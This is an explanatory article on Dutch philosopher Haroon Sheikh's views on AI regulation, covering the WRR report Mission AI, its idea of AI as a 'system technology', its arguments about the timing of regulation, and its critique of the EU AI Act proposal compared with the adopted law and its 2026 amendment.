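# Haroon Sheikh's views on AI regulation and the EU AI Act

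## Who Haroon Sheikh is and what he means by a system technology

Haroon Sheikh is a Dutch philosopher and political scientist who studies how governments deal with new technologies. He is a senior research fellow at the Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR), an independent body that advises the Dutch government and parliament on long-term questions. He also holds an endowed chair in Strategic Governance of Global Technologies at VU Amsterdam. His views on regulating artificial intelligence (AI) appear mainly in *Mission AI* (2023), by Sheikh, Corien Prins and Erik Schrijvers, the English edition of a 2021 WRR report. The three writers classed AI as a "system technology", like the steam engine, electricity and the internal combustion engine, and searched the history of those technologies for lessons about what government should do. The European Union was drafting the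 AI Act, its general law on AI, while they worked, and they took a position on the draft.

### His posts and his part in *Mission AI*

Sheikh studied public administration, political science and philosophy in Leiden and Oxford, rather than law or computer science, and wrote his doctoral thesis on the influence of ancient traditions on modern societies. According to the WRR's profile of him, he researched emerging markets for two investment firms and led Freedomlab, a think tank on new technology and global power, from 2015 to 2018. He has worked at the WRR since October 2018, according to VU Amsterdam's staff page, *prof. dr. Haroon Sheikh*. In an interview with Marjolein de Jong (2023), *The West will have to run to keep up*, he described himself as essentially a philosopher, particularly interested in how innovations such as AI interact with shifts in power between countries.

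He also advises international bodies, including an expert committee of the Council of Europe. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), a review of the evidence on advanced AI, lists him as the Dutch member of an advisory panel nominated by 30 governments, the UN, the EU and the OECD. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026) lists him as one of 92 authors. A report with so many authors is weak evidence of any one contributor's opinions, so *Mission AI* and his interviews are better sources for Sheikh's own views.

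*Mission AI* is a joint work, and the Dutch original, *Opgave ai* (2021), had more authors than the English title page suggests. The WRR sent it to Prime Minister Mark Rutte on 5 November 2021 in reply to a cabinet request for advice on AI and "public values". Six people wrote it: Prins, a law professor who chaired the council; Sheikh and Schrijvers, who coordinated the project; Mark Bovens, a council member; and Eline de Jong and Monique Steijns, who belonged to the staff. The council issued the text in the name of all its members, who did not include Sheikh, a researcher on the staff. The recommendations are therefore an institution's advice, which he helped to write and has since defended in public as something "we" recommended.

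Two elements of *Mission AI*, its historical method and its worry about dominant firms, can be attributed to Sheikh with some confidence. Two years before the report came out, he told Leers (2019), in *Bestuurder, ken je beperkingen* ("Director, know your limitations"), that digitalisation resembled the arrival of the motor car, which society had integrated through driving licences, traffic rules and number plates. He added that new technologies had almost always brought giant companies with them. The WRR also commissioned a background paper on AI's place among earlier technologies from Freedomlab, the think tank he used to lead. The finer legal judgements are harder to attribute, because Prins has worked on the regulation of technology for three decades and there is no chapter-by-chapter attribution in the preface.

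### The three marks of a system technology

Sheikh and colleagues defined AI as systems that analyse their surroundings and act with some autonomy to reach specific goals, a definition they borrowed from an expert group of the European Commission. They rejected a wider definition that counts every algorithm as AI, because it would include pocket calculators and cookbooks. They also rejected the strictest definition, full imitation of human intelligence, because AI did not yet exist by that standard.

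A system technology has three characteristics. People use it nearly everywhere, in many sectors, processes and products. It keeps improving, becoming cheaper and more efficient. And it leads to complementary innovations, which are inventions and new ways of working in other fields that build on it and eventually raise productivity across the economy. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg proposed these criteria in the 1990s to define what they called a general-purpose technology.

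Electricity passes the test. It powers factories, street lamps, escalators and toothbrushes. It has also improved, with the price of light falling about four-hundredfold since the early nineteenth century. The third mark took longer to appear. Households were slow to adopt electricity while candles and gas lamps worked well enough, and demand grew faster only after manufacturers offered electric irons and other appliances. Factory owners had to rearrange their buildings around power cables, and it took years for the whole economy to become more productive.

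A toaster does not qualify as a system technology. Many kitchens have one, and manufacturers have no doubt improved it, but it only browns bread, and no other industry has reorganised around it. An ordinary technology relates to a system technology roughly as the toaster relates to electricity, which made it and many other products possible. Sheikh and colleagues put the lawnmower and the microscope in the same group as the toaster. The printing press is harder to classify because it changed whole societies while doing a single kind of work, and researchers disagree about whether such inventions qualify. By one count, the literature includes 28 general-purpose technologies, far more than the four or five usually named.

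In 2021 Sheikh and colleagues concluded that AI met all three criteria. For the first two, they could point to its use in farming, manufacturing, finance, medicine and government, and to a run of technical advances driven by research and growing computing power. On the third, they conceded that AI was too young for anyone to demonstrate complementary innovations conclusively, so they relied on early signs and on forecasts of productivity growth from consultancies such as McKinsey and PwC. That was a reasonable bet, given how long electricity took, but forecasts from firms that sell advice on AI are weak support for a classification on which the rest of the argument depends so heavily.

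### What the word "system" adds

Sheikh and colleagues had two reasons for giving general-purpose technologies a new name, even if the marks are the same. Economists who use the older term mostly want to measure growth, while the WRR team wanted to describe qualitative changes in society and didn't need a growth model. Those economists also argue about which inventions belong on the list and when each era began, but the team didn't need exact dates for its purpose.

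The other reason for the term is that "system" emphasizes that such a technology consists of many parts that only work together, whereas "general-purpose" emphasizes versatility. Electricity needs generators and cables, and AI needs data and hardware. "System" also refers to the systems and processes in society that the technology alters. Technology and society change each other through decades of trial, adaptation and negotiation, a process Sheikh and colleagues call embedding. Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021) also looked beyond the economists' term in *Artificial Intelligence’s New Clothes*, subtitled "From General Purpose Technology to Large Technical System".

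The main consequence for regulation concerns what the English edition often calls civic values, which are goods that government must protect, such as privacy, equality, safety and democratic control. If people can use AI in any setting, it can affect every value that matters there, and nobody can list them all beforehand. Cities installed running water to prevent disease, for example, but it also relieved women of one of the heaviest household chores. Sheikh and colleagues cited an inventory of more than 300 ethical codes and guidelines for AI. They considered such lists useful for present problems, but feared that officials would treat them as complete and believe AI was under control once they had ticked every item.

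One weakness of this way of thinking is that a category with loose borders and no numbers is hard to refute. Whatever happens with AI, some episode from the history of steam, electricity, engines or computers will probably resemble it. Sheikh and his colleagues partly guarded against this by denying that history simply repeats itself, and by setting out how AI differs from its predecessors and how those differ from one another. AI is closer to electricity than to the engine, for instance, because people encounter it only inside other products and because researchers worked on it long before anyone knew its lucrative uses. Citizens' groups, scientists and the press also have more influence now than they had in the age of steam.

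The comparison between AI and earlier system technologies is weakest on autonomy. In an ordinary car, the driver makes the brake act on the wheel, but in a self-driving car the control system decides when to brake. Following the philosopher Luciano Floridi, Sheikh and colleagues call this a third-order technology: one technology makes a second act on a third, with no person in between. They acknowledged that this raises questions of human control and legal liability. Electricity and combustion engines did not make such decisions, so their history offers limited help in working out who should be responsible for a machine that does.

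### Five tasks, and the one about rules

Sheikh and colleagues used the earlier cases to identify five tasks that any society faces when it embeds a system technology. Demystification means replacing inflated hopes and fears with a realistic idea of what the technology can do. Contextualization means building the technical and social surroundings in which it will work, such as good data and trained staff. Engagement means giving a say to the people the technology affects, since large companies and governments tend to adopt it first and gain power from it. Regulation means deciding what legal and other frameworks the technology requires. Positioning means working out how a country should relate to others in economic competition and security. The tasks overlap, and Sheikh and colleagues warned against treating them as a sequence.

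In discussing the first task, Sheikh and colleagues dismissed the fear that malevolent AI might take over the world as unrealistic. This judgement also influences the fourth task, as they wanted lawmakers to attend to other kinds of danger. Sheikh seems to have kept this view for some time. The organisers of a lecture he gave in October 2023, University of Twente's *Artificial intelligence beyond the hype* (2023), promised that he would debunk "hypes and sci-fi scenarios".

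They asked for a move "from reaction to action". Reaction here means legislating only when an acute, well-defined problem appears, such as a biased fraud-detection system. Prins and colleagues put it more strongly in Dutch: "van reactie naar regie". *Regie* is what a film director does, and the word implies that government takes charge of where things are going. They recommended connecting AI rules to a debate about the "digital living environment" and drawing up a broad legislative agenda for it, much as a government plans land use. They also recommended using legislation to steer three developments: surveillance and data collection, the public sector's dependence on private companies, and the concentration of power in a few large firms. "Regulation" in *Mission AI* therefore covers much more than safety requirements for AI products.

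### The AI Act, and the date of the book

The AI Act has a narrower design, with stricter rules for riskier uses. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted a heavily revised version in 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 and have amended it since. The law prohibits a small group of practices, such as certain forms of social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people on their behaviour and treats them worse for it in unrelated matters. It allows high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applicants or assesses creditworthiness, only if the provider manages the risks, documents the system and makes human oversight possible. For chatbots and deepfakes, the main duty is to let people know that they are dealing with a machine or with artificial images. Most other applications,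 such as spam filters, face few or no new obligations.

The law also has rules, separate from these tiers, for general-purpose AI models, which can serve many different tasks and include the models behind chatbots. Despite the similar name, this legal category covers particular models and is unrelated to the three marks of economists' general-purpose technologies. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not include it.

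Sheikh and his co-authors had no reason to ask for one either. They completed the Dutch text a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They adapted the English edition for foreign readers but did not update it. *Artificial Intelligence is the new system technology*, the WRR's announcement of the book on 31 January 2023, still referred to the European Union's "proposal". Sheikh and his co-authors did know about large language models. They opened their first chapter with a 2020 newspaper essay that GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, had partly written, and they used it as an example of hype.

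In his 2023 interview with de Jong, Sheikh said that the launch of models like ChatGPT had suddenly made many of the report's questions about control and coordination very relevant. He was probably right, but the report's answers are less applicable to the AI Act, because every comment on the Act in *Mission AI* refers to the 2021 proposal, which had no specific rules for such models.

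## Why rules should grow with the technology, and why government should not wait

Sheikh and colleagues drew the argument about timing in *Mission AI* from the history of earlier technologies, so it depends less on the 2021 proposal than their comments on the AI Act do. Much of what AI will do to society is still unknown, so they saw reason to be slow with special rules. But government also has reason to hurry, because it loses influence over a technology as people come to depend on it. They concluded that legislators should begin with small steps and prepare at once for a much larger role.

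### Small steps first

The effects of a system technology are hard to list beforehand and often take decades to appear. Sheikh and colleagues expected many of AI's risks to become clear only after organisations had used it intensively and on a large scale, because the systems are complex and their behaviour varies with the setting. In Delta's *AI is here to stay, but how can we avoid undesirable consequences*, an interview about the Dutch report, Geert-Jan Houben of TU Delft agreed that new technologies involve trial and error. He wanted to limit the bad effects without giving up the opportunities.

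Many special rules for AI would therefore be premature. A legislator can prescribe a braking distance for cars without naming a type of brake, because engineers understand what brakes do. Lawmakers did not yet know which properties of AI would matter, and a rule that looks neutral may favour one technique. If the law ranks explanation above accuracy, for instance, systems that follow written rules gain an advantage over deep learning systems, which find their own patterns in large amounts of data.

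The small steps that Sheikh and colleagues favored still include legislation. They wanted government to deal with known risks fairly soon, mostly by clarifying or amending existing law, and they sorted the work using four categories from the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses. Sometimes a technology creates a practice that needs its own rule. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, requires human involvement when an automated system processes personal data in a way that affects someone's legal position. Sometimes a dangerous use spreads before anyone controls it. In the late nineteenth century, chaotic power lines electrocuted people in cities until regulations made the private utilities responsible for network safety. Sometimes a technology overturns an assumption behind an old law. Dutch law against child pornography aimed to stop the exploitation of real children, and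 parliament widened it in 2002 because digital editing had made it possible to produce such images without abusing a child.

In the remaining category, the existing law may be adequate, but nobody is sure that it applies. Electricity raised this problem in the Netherlands, because the law on theft dealt with the removal of goods and a thief cannot carry electricity away. On 23 May 1921 the Dutch supreme court ruled that people could steal electricity, so the old provision was enough. The question of who is liable for the actions of an AI system also belongs in this category.

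The 1921 ruling shows how far old law can stretch, but the legislator can rely on a court only in this category. The other three require new or amended rules. The ruling also came decades after the first urban power networks, because judges cannot clarify the law until someone brings a case. The WRR considered such delays harmful, since uncertainty about what the law permits, including which data developers may use, holds back useful applications too. Although it thought many AI rules were premature, it recommended early provisions on automated decisions, liability, archiving and the legal status of autonomous systems.

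### Why influence shrinks

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A government can easily change a technology early on, but it does not yet know what needs changing. By the time it knows, change has become slow and expensive. Some people conclude that government should leave young technologies alone, while others conclude that it will miss its chance if it does.

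Sheikh and colleagues attributed the rising cost to path dependence, which means that earlier choices narrow later ones. Road builders often follow an old route, even a poor one, because moving the houses and shops along it would cost too much. At some point one design becomes the norm and its rivals disappear, which is called closure. Around 1900, inventors were trying electric cars alongside several kinds of combustion engine. Petrol won, partly because electric cars had a limited range. The best design does not always win. VHS beat technically better video systems on price and support. After closure, people stop discussing the alternatives, and other products and habits develop around the winner.

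The WRR went further than Collingridge and called it unrealistic to think that anyone could still change AI's path after closure. The car is a poor example for so strong a claim, because electric cars came back after about a century. Collingridge's claim that late change is expensive and slow fits the evidence better.

If legislators wait, they also leave the companies that write software to decide by themselves how it governs people's behaviour. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued in 1999 that software design governs behaviour alongside law, markets and social norms. Platforms, for example, use algorithms to police their users' posts. Sheikh and colleagues treated the internet as the cautionary example, because governments did little to regulate it and a handful of American firms shaped social media.

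Sheikh and colleagues saw some use in voluntary codes as a stopgap. Companies can adopt a code faster than a parliament can pass a law, and the people who write it know the work. But well-meaning firms tend to sign up while the makers of more controversial applications stay away, and outsiders find private rules hard to enforce. They also rejected the popular comparison with medical ethics, because doctors share the aim of patient health and work under licences and professional duties of care, while AI developers have no common aim and no profession that can hold them to account.

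The team accepted the Collingridge dilemma only in part, however. The ethicist Wendell Wallach had called it a dogma, and they agreed that it was too simple because it overlooks the many forces that act on a technology at every stage. They argued that between a technology's arrival and its closure there are one or more tipping points, when people can see the problems and still do something about them. This window can last for years or close quickly, and it is shorter when the technology develops fast or spreads widely, as the mobile phone did.

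### The motor car as the worked example

In 2019 Sheikh, in his own name, compared digitalisation with the arrival of the car, and the Dutch report *Mission AI* develops the comparison. In 1921, a century before the report, Henry Ford had only recently shown that he could mass-produce cars. People called them "horseless carriages", horses were still better for many purposes, and there was no reliable road network. No legislator then could have drafted today's traffic law.

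Rules for cars developed as problems appeared. More cars caused more accidents, which led to large protests in the United States and Europe. Number plates, driving tests, traffic rules, road signs, insurance, seat belts and airbags followed over the decades. Some of these measures applied to the vehicle and others to the driver. The rules could be specific. For example, Dutch motorists must insure themselves against damage to others, but cyclists need not, because a car can do much more harm.

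The car also forced governments to decide where roads should run and who could use them. Cyclists, pedestrians and people too poor to own a car lost access to parts of the road network. Legislators then had to deal with congestion, urban pollution and greenhouse gases, which even a careful driver in a safe car helps to cause.

In the United States, the car lobby got its way and the car became the dominant means of transport. European countries developed public transport and made more allowance for pedestrians, which helped people with less money get around. Europe's older, denser cities must account for part of the difference. Still, both places had the same engine, so the example supports the claim that political choices can change how a technology affects society.

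### From the product to the digital living environment

Sheikh and colleagues expected the object of AI regulation to widen in the same way. They illustrated this with a diagram of five layers: technology, use, "regulating or not", structural effects and digital environment. The middle label is odd because it names a decision, while the others name things a government could regulate. The Dutch visual summary by Prins and colleagues has the equivalent words, "Wel of niet reguleren", so the label isn't a translation error. The text beside that diagram lists only the other four as possible objects of regulation, and describes the rules of the time as aimed mostly at the technology and its direct use.

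A facial-recognition doorbell shows the difference between the layers. A rule about the technology might require the camera to identify people accurately, and a rule about use might limit what the owner does with the pictures. Neither would settle whether residents should record everyone who walks down the street, or whether the company that sells the doorbell should profit from the data. These questions concern the digital living environment as a whole.

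The broad legislative agenda in the seventh recommendation of *Mission AI* would have to answer such questions. According to the WRR, the agenda should set out policy goals, a philosophy of governance, the available instruments and a plan for implementation. The council's model was a 234-page paper on "legislation for the information superhighway", which the Dutch Ministry of Justice published in 1998. The paper surveyed the technology and the law, compared other countries, and proposed which statutes to add, amend or repeal, with a ranked plan of action. Sheikh and his colleagues preferred it to the Dutch Digitalisation Strategy of their own day, which they regarded as largely a list of action points.

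The 1998 paper is an awkward model because it was about the internet, which is also the team's main example of what happens when governments fail to act. The Netherlands had the kind of plan the team recommended, including a discussion of markets, but American platforms still came to dominate social media. Perhaps a small country could not have prevented that, in which case a national agenda for AI has the same limit. In *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)* (2022), a letter replying to the report, the Dutch cabinet agreed that AI is a system technology and that government must play a prominent part, but added that AI regulation takes place mainly at European level.

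### Three developments that could not wait

The eighth recommendation addresses surveillance, public dependence on private companies and concentrated power, none of which is unique to AI. All three were visible in 2021, so the WRR saw no reason to wait for more evidence.

Surveillance has become a source of income. Spotify can use Google Maps to see what its users listen to while driving, and Google can add their musical taste to its profiles of them. Safeguards for single applications do not address that business model, so the WRR wanted government to review its surveillance legislation as a whole.

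When government depends on suppliers, public decisions can shift to them without anyone having chosen this. Sheikh and colleagues cited a finding by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights that vendors often decided how Dutch local authorities' AI systems were designed. One vendor's interpretation of a national rule then became the practice in every municipality that used its software. The WRR proposed that government secure control over core digital facilities, building them itself if necessary, and use its purchasing power to protect civic values.

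Electricity was the precedent for concentrated power. Shortly before the First World War, General Electric, Westinghouse, Siemens and AEG had become the largest companies in the world, and they agreed to divide the export market for electrical equipment. Governments later broke up monopolies in oil and electricity or turned them into public utilities. The WRR urged the Dutch government to amend competition law faster. Critics faulted that law for judging harm mainly by prices, which means it can do little about free services.

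Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, gave some reason to doubt that control of AI will become as concentrated as control of the internet. He works at the same university as Sheikh but does not cite him or the WRR. He argued that AI applications resemble plug-ins because users can easily replace one model with another, and that efficient models such as China's DeepSeek have made size less decisive. The two analyses partly concern different markets. Crum wrote about models and applications, whereas Sheikh and colleagues also examined the underlying infrastructure, including the Dutch cloud market, which Amazon, Microsoft and Google led. A hospital might be able to switch chatbots quickly and still be unable to leave its cloud provider.

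### How much a few technologies can prove

The claim that government's role always grows rests mainly on a small sample of steam, electricity, the combustion engine and the computer, and the team picked technologies that had already spread everywhere. The older cases also come from a period when Western governments were taking on more of nearly everything, from schooling to pensions. Traffic law may have grown as much because the state was growing as because of the nature of the car. The trend has also partly reversed, as many European governments later sold their railways and power companies or opened them to competition, although they usually set up regulators for the new markets.

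A bigger difficulty for policy is that these histories show what governments did, but not whether they did it at the right time. Steam engines polluted city air until government required taller chimneys, and nobody would recommend that delay as a model. The pattern supports a modest forecast that rules for AI will multiply over many years and cover matters nobody has thought of yet, but it cannot show that a slow start is best. That claim depends on Sheikh and colleagues' separate argument that early rules are likely to miss the real problems because lawmakers know too little.

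### Too early or too late

Lawmakers who follow this advice can act too early or too late, and it gives them no date. The WRR told them to accept a long and uncertain process, but also warned "do not wait too long before acting". These warnings conflict less than they first appear to, because they mostly apply to different things. Detailed rules for AI as such could be premature while laws on surveillance and market power were urgent. But the warnings still conflict when a new use of AI has uncertain effects.

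Sheikh and colleagues proposed watching for early-warning signals. Courts hear from people affected by algorithms, inspectorates see new products such as AI-based medical devices reach the market, and members of parliament learn of incidents. Some of this was already happening. Dutch financial supervisors had investigated AI in insurance, and the Court of Audit had examined government algorithms and called for better supervision and quality control. Sheikh and colleagues come closest to naming a trigger when they say that feedback to politicians matters more as problems become more general or harder to solve within existing law. An official could use that test, but it has no threshold, and somebody must first collect the signals.

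Collecting them has proved difficult. The WRR itself cited the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authorities wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, as a failure of feedback. Two years after the WRR's report, *Rapportage AI algoritmerisicos Nederland najaar 2023* (2023), a Dutch survey of the risks of AI and algorithms, acknowledged that too little was known about where and when things went wrong. It cautiously estimated that the risks had grown across the board over the previous year. Efforts to control them lagged behind innovation, partly because legal frameworks and product standards were still being developed. This suggests that legislators are waiting for signals about risk while the people who manage the risk are waiting for legislation.

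### Decades of history and the pace of AI

The Dutch government's handling of the report shows how poorly the pace of government matches the pace of AI. The WRR delivered its advice in November 2021, and ministers replied on 7 October 2022. A parliamentary committee debated the reply on 25 January 2023, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)* (2023). OpenAI had released ChatGPT between the reply and the debate. Fourteen months from advice to debate is quick by the standards of traffic law, but AI changed in that time.

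In 2026, developers replace their leading models within months, so a lesson drawn from changes that took decades looks even weaker. Part of it may still hold, because Sheikh and colleagues were writing about how long societies take to adapt. Factories needed years to reorganise around electricity, and hospitals and courts may need years to reorganise around AI, however fast the models improve. But cars and electricity needed new roads and cables, whereas people can use a chatbot on phones and computers they already own. For consumer uses at least, governments have largely lost the slow early stage in which they could watch and learn.

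Developers can correct software remotely, without the expensive recall a car might need. Sheikh and colleagues acknowledged this advantage but found it only partly reassuring. Technology companies had grown used to releasing unfinished products and letting users find the flaws, a habit that becomes more dangerous once decisions with major effects on people's lives depend on AI. They also wrote that faster development leaves less room to intervene. At AI's present speed, that premise supports acting earlier than the rest of their argument suggests.

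Crum also regarded AI's uncertainty as a reason for a more interventionist approach, partly because companies cannot create public trust by themselves and so have their own interest in regulation. He drew on "experimentalist governance", Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin's theory in which governments facing a poorly understood problem try different rules, monitor one another's results and revise. His main subject was whether the AI Act would become a world standard. He doubted it would, because the law consists largely of procedures and leaves many standards open, but those features also make it suitable for learning.

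Both positions allow rules to change with experience, but they differ over where that experience comes from. Sheikh and colleagues, who welcomed the 2021 proposal as an early step, wanted courts, regulators and parliament to alert a legislator, who would then act. Under the approach Crum described, an early law can itself produce information, because it obliges companies to document their choices, register certain systems and, for the most powerful models, track serious incidents. That information would help fill the knowledge gap the Dutch risk survey found in 2023.

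Early laws miss things. Crum accepted that some provisions of the AI Act might never have any practical effect, and the EU's legislators had to add rules for general-purpose AI models after ChatGPT appeared. That episode supports the Dutch team's warning about acting on too little knowledge, but it is stronger evidence for starting early, because the EU already had a draft law it could amend. A government still waiting for signals would have had to start from nothing.

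## What he says about the EU AI Act

In *Mission AI*, Sheikh and colleagues welcomed the European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021. They thought the Commission had acted in good time and had found a sensible way to sort the uses of AI, but they objected that the draft dealt with risks and set no positive aims. They examined it through four choices that any legislator faces with a new technology: general or specific rules, rules that do or do not name a technique, national or European rules, and public law or self-regulation. The adopted AI Act and its 2026 amendment address some of their criticisms. Sheikh has said less about the final law than about the claim that such laws hold Europe back.

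### An early law without positive aims

Sheikh and colleagues approved of the risk tiers because the Commission considered an AI system's purpose and setting as well as its technology. As an example, they said biometric identification was banned in principle, with exceptions such as searching for missing children. This overstated the proposed ban, which covered only live identification by police in public places. They expected the tiers to show authorities early where problems were arising, much as the first traffic accidents had done for cars.

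They objected mainly to the proposal's legal basis. The Commission relied on the EU's power to build a single market, because it wanted to prevent a patchwork of national rules and give companies a healthy market for AI. Such a law sets minimum requirements for what companies may sell, but does nothing for applications that society needs and the market will not supply. For instance, there may be no company willing to build a diagnostic tool for a rare disease, even if the tool would meet every requirement in the proposal.

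The objection describes the law correctly but is weaker as a criticism of the Commission. Food safety law doesn't dictate what farmers grow either, and governments that want particular crops usually pay for them. The adopted Act contains a few supportive measures, such as regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new systems under an authority's supervision. *Digitale omnibus inzake AI* (2026), the amending regulation from the European Parliament and Council of the EU, adds a sandbox at EU level and gives smaller companies priority access. But the objection still holds, because the Act doesn't set out which public purposes AI should serve.

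### Transparency and the limits of general rules

Sheikh and colleagues doubted that rules covering all AI would work for long, and used transparency as their test case. Almost everyone wants AI systems to be transparent and explainable, because otherwise citizens cannot tell whether a decision violated their rights and courts struggle to decide who is liable. But the words mean different things in different settings. According to a study Sheikh and colleagues cited, scientists tend to take "explainable" to mean explainable to other scientists. A doctor who relies on AI for a diagnosis needs enough detail to obtain the patient's informed consent. A company that discloses how its algorithm works may give away its business model.

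The timing of an explanation also matters, because a duty to explain a system before anyone uses it could rule out some neural networks. The legal scholar Christopher Reed therefore wanted that duty only where AI threatens fundamental rights or where the public needs reassurance about safety. Mistakes also vary in seriousness. An AI system might prompt an official to phone someone about a fine they do not owe, while a self-driving car that misreads its sensors might kill someone.

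Sheikh and his colleagues concluded that legislators mostly need specific rules, but they made an exception for government's own use of AI, where general principles of good administration already bind every department. They also thought that a 1990s list of principles for information technology, which included confidentiality, integrity and transparency, was still useful.

They largely agreed with the Commission on this choice. They called its approach "specific" and its framework "horizontal", and both descriptions are accurate because a single law covers all sectors while the duties depend on the use. The transparency duties in the adopted Act also vary by use. Providers of high-risk systems must give adequate instructions to the organisations that use them, whereas chatbots need only a simple notice. Companies that generate images or text with AI must mark the output as artificial, and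 the 2026 amendment gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply.

*Mission AI* mostly reports other people's criticism of the tiers. Some commentators wanted a wider ban on biometric identification. Others asked why the ban on social scoring covered only public bodies when companies score people as well. Sheikh and his colleagues did not clearly endorse either point. The adopted Act extends the social scoring ban to companies. It also prohibits further biometric practices, such as building face databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet, but police may still use live identification in narrow circumstances.

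The authors warned that a ban on manipulative AI is easy to evade because a vendor can design a system that its buyers can modify. The 2026 amendment addresses this problem for one type of harm. It bans AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or sexual abuse material involving children. The ban covers systems made for that purpose and systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. A provider must take account of foreseeable attempts to get around those safeguards, so it can't escape the ban just by pointing to the system's stated purpose.

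### Defining AI, and the models that had no single purpose

A definition of AI that names techniques goes out of date, but one that names none may cover too much. Sheikh and colleagues had already given two reasons for rules specific to AI: neutral rules are hard to write for a technology that lawmakers do not understand, and AI applications keep changing after delivery. They were not very worried that such rules would lag behind. As the American chief justice Warren Burger said half a century earlier, the law need not keep pace with science. They wanted legislators to decide case by case, and pointed out that the Dutch Road Traffic Act covers everyone on the road but has special provisions for motorists.

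The Commission combined the two methods in 2021. It defined AI by its function, as software that produces outputs such as predictions or decisions for objectives set by people, and added an annex listing techniques, which it could update. Sheikh and colleagues explained why and reported others' criticism that the annex made the law's scope much broader than its more targeted requirements. The annex did include ordinary statistical methods that few people would call AI.

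Parliament and the Council removed the annex. Article 3 of the adopted Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs. This excludes software that only follows rules written by people, which addresses the complaint about the annex. The definition still deliberately covers many more systems than those with heavy duties under the Act.

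General-purpose AI models caused more trouble than the definition did. Sheikh and colleagues praised the Commission's tiers most for taking a system's intended purpose into account. That feature worked least well after ChatGPT appeared, because it assumed that a system has such a purpose. The model behind a chatbot can help with a love letter or a medical question, so its developer cannot say beforehand which tier it belongs to.

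The legislators solved this by regulating the models directly. Developers must document them, publish a summary of the training material and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. This threshold is very technology-specific and may become outdated as developers learn to do more with less computing power, though the Commission can change it.

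*Mission AI* advised choosing between neutral and specific law case by case, which allows for such rules, though it did not ask for them. The copyright duties also partly address a complaint by Sheikh and colleagues that the proposal left open what EU copyright law meant for access to training data. Developers must now respect a copyright holder's formal refusal, but the Act does not settle every dispute about when training is lawful.

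### What Europe left to national governments

Technologies that people use everywhere need some common standards, such as agreed voltages for electricity and shared protocols for the internet. Sheikh and colleagues accepted that much of the law on AI should be European, and an EU regulation has the advantage of applying directly in every member state. But they didn't think lawmaking at one level could deal with everything. Autonomous weapons, for example, raise questions for international law, while the EU already had its own licensing rules for medical devices.

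They feared that gaps in the proposal would leave people facing different national rules. The legal scholar Dan Svantesson had warned of "hyperregulation", in which one country requires what another forbids. Cloud storage makes this worse because a provider may move data between countries as capacity allows, making it unclear whose law applies.

Sheikh and colleagues themselves listed several subjects that the Commission had left out. They asked how automated decisions would affect citizens' legal position and the principle that government may act only on the basis of law. They also asked whether Dutch administrative law needed changing and how public bodies should archive algorithms. The AI Act still leaves most of these questions to national legislators. Their list also included competition, but that criticism is much weaker now because the EU has a separate law for the largest platforms,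 the Digital Markets Act, which they discussed while it was still a proposal.

### Companies and the bodies that write the standards

By 2020 the heads of Google and Microsoft were publicly asking for AI regulation. Sheikh and colleagues attributed this partly to a fear of losing market share, and they did not think companies could regulate AI on their own. The AI researchers Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis had pointed out that developers rarely stress-tested their systems or built in fallbacks, such as the duplicate brakes engineers put in other machines.

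Sheikh and colleagues did not think better engineering would be enough, because companies tend to offer technical solutions while discrimination is mainly a social problem. A company can also obey every rule and still contribute to a change in employment that no single company can manage. They also thought that the makers of autonomous weapons should not decide whether armies use them. They did see a role for self-regulation within limits that government sets. The legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops had argued that pure self-regulation hardly exists. Legislators often set basic standards and let a sector work out the details.

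The Commission's proposal for the AI Act left much of the detail to CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, which were to write technical standards for matters such as documentation, logging and human oversight. Sheikh and colleagues remarked that few people had noticed how much would depend on these bodies. They warned that companies can lobby them, that interest groups often lack the money and expertise to take part, and that the bodies know little about fundamental rights. They added that other commentators feared consumers would be poorly protected.

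These warnings still apply. Under the adopted Act, authorities presume that a company meets a legal requirement if it follows the matching European standard, so the standard largely determines what counts as adequate human oversight. The Act requires standards bodies to seek balanced participation and allows the Commission to write common specifications when standards fall short. Even so, the Bertelsmann Stiftung study *Simplifying European AI Regulation* discusses accessibility and stakeholder representation in standard-setting as separate issues.

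Sheikh and colleagues worried about who would write the standards, but the more immediate problem was that the standards were late. The national authorities were late too, and the European Parliament and Council of the EU gave both delays as reasons for postponing the rules on high-risk systems. For uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, the rules start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. If a model of high-risk system was on the market before the relevant date, companies may keep selling it without new obligations as long as its design does not change significantly.

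This weakens *Mission AI*'s praise for early action. The bans and the duties for general-purpose models already apply, but the main rules for high-risk uses will start more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them. Until then, authorities will get little of the early insight that Sheikh and his colleagues expected from the risk tiers.

### Complaints and explanations

Critics of the proposal also observed that citizens and interest groups had no right to complain, seek redress or dispute a decision. Only companies with obligations under the law could challenge an authority's actions. Sheikh and colleagues reported this criticism sympathetically. They noted that such rights had helped courts develop the law in other fields, particularly where powerful companies seemed to have too much influence over policy. This also matters for their argument about timing, because courts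 can give early warnings only if someone can bring a case.

The adopted Act partly addresses the criticism. Under Article 85, any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. Article 86 gives people a right to a clear explanation of AI's role when a high-risk system has contributed to a decision that seriously affects them. Consumer organisations can also bring collective actions.

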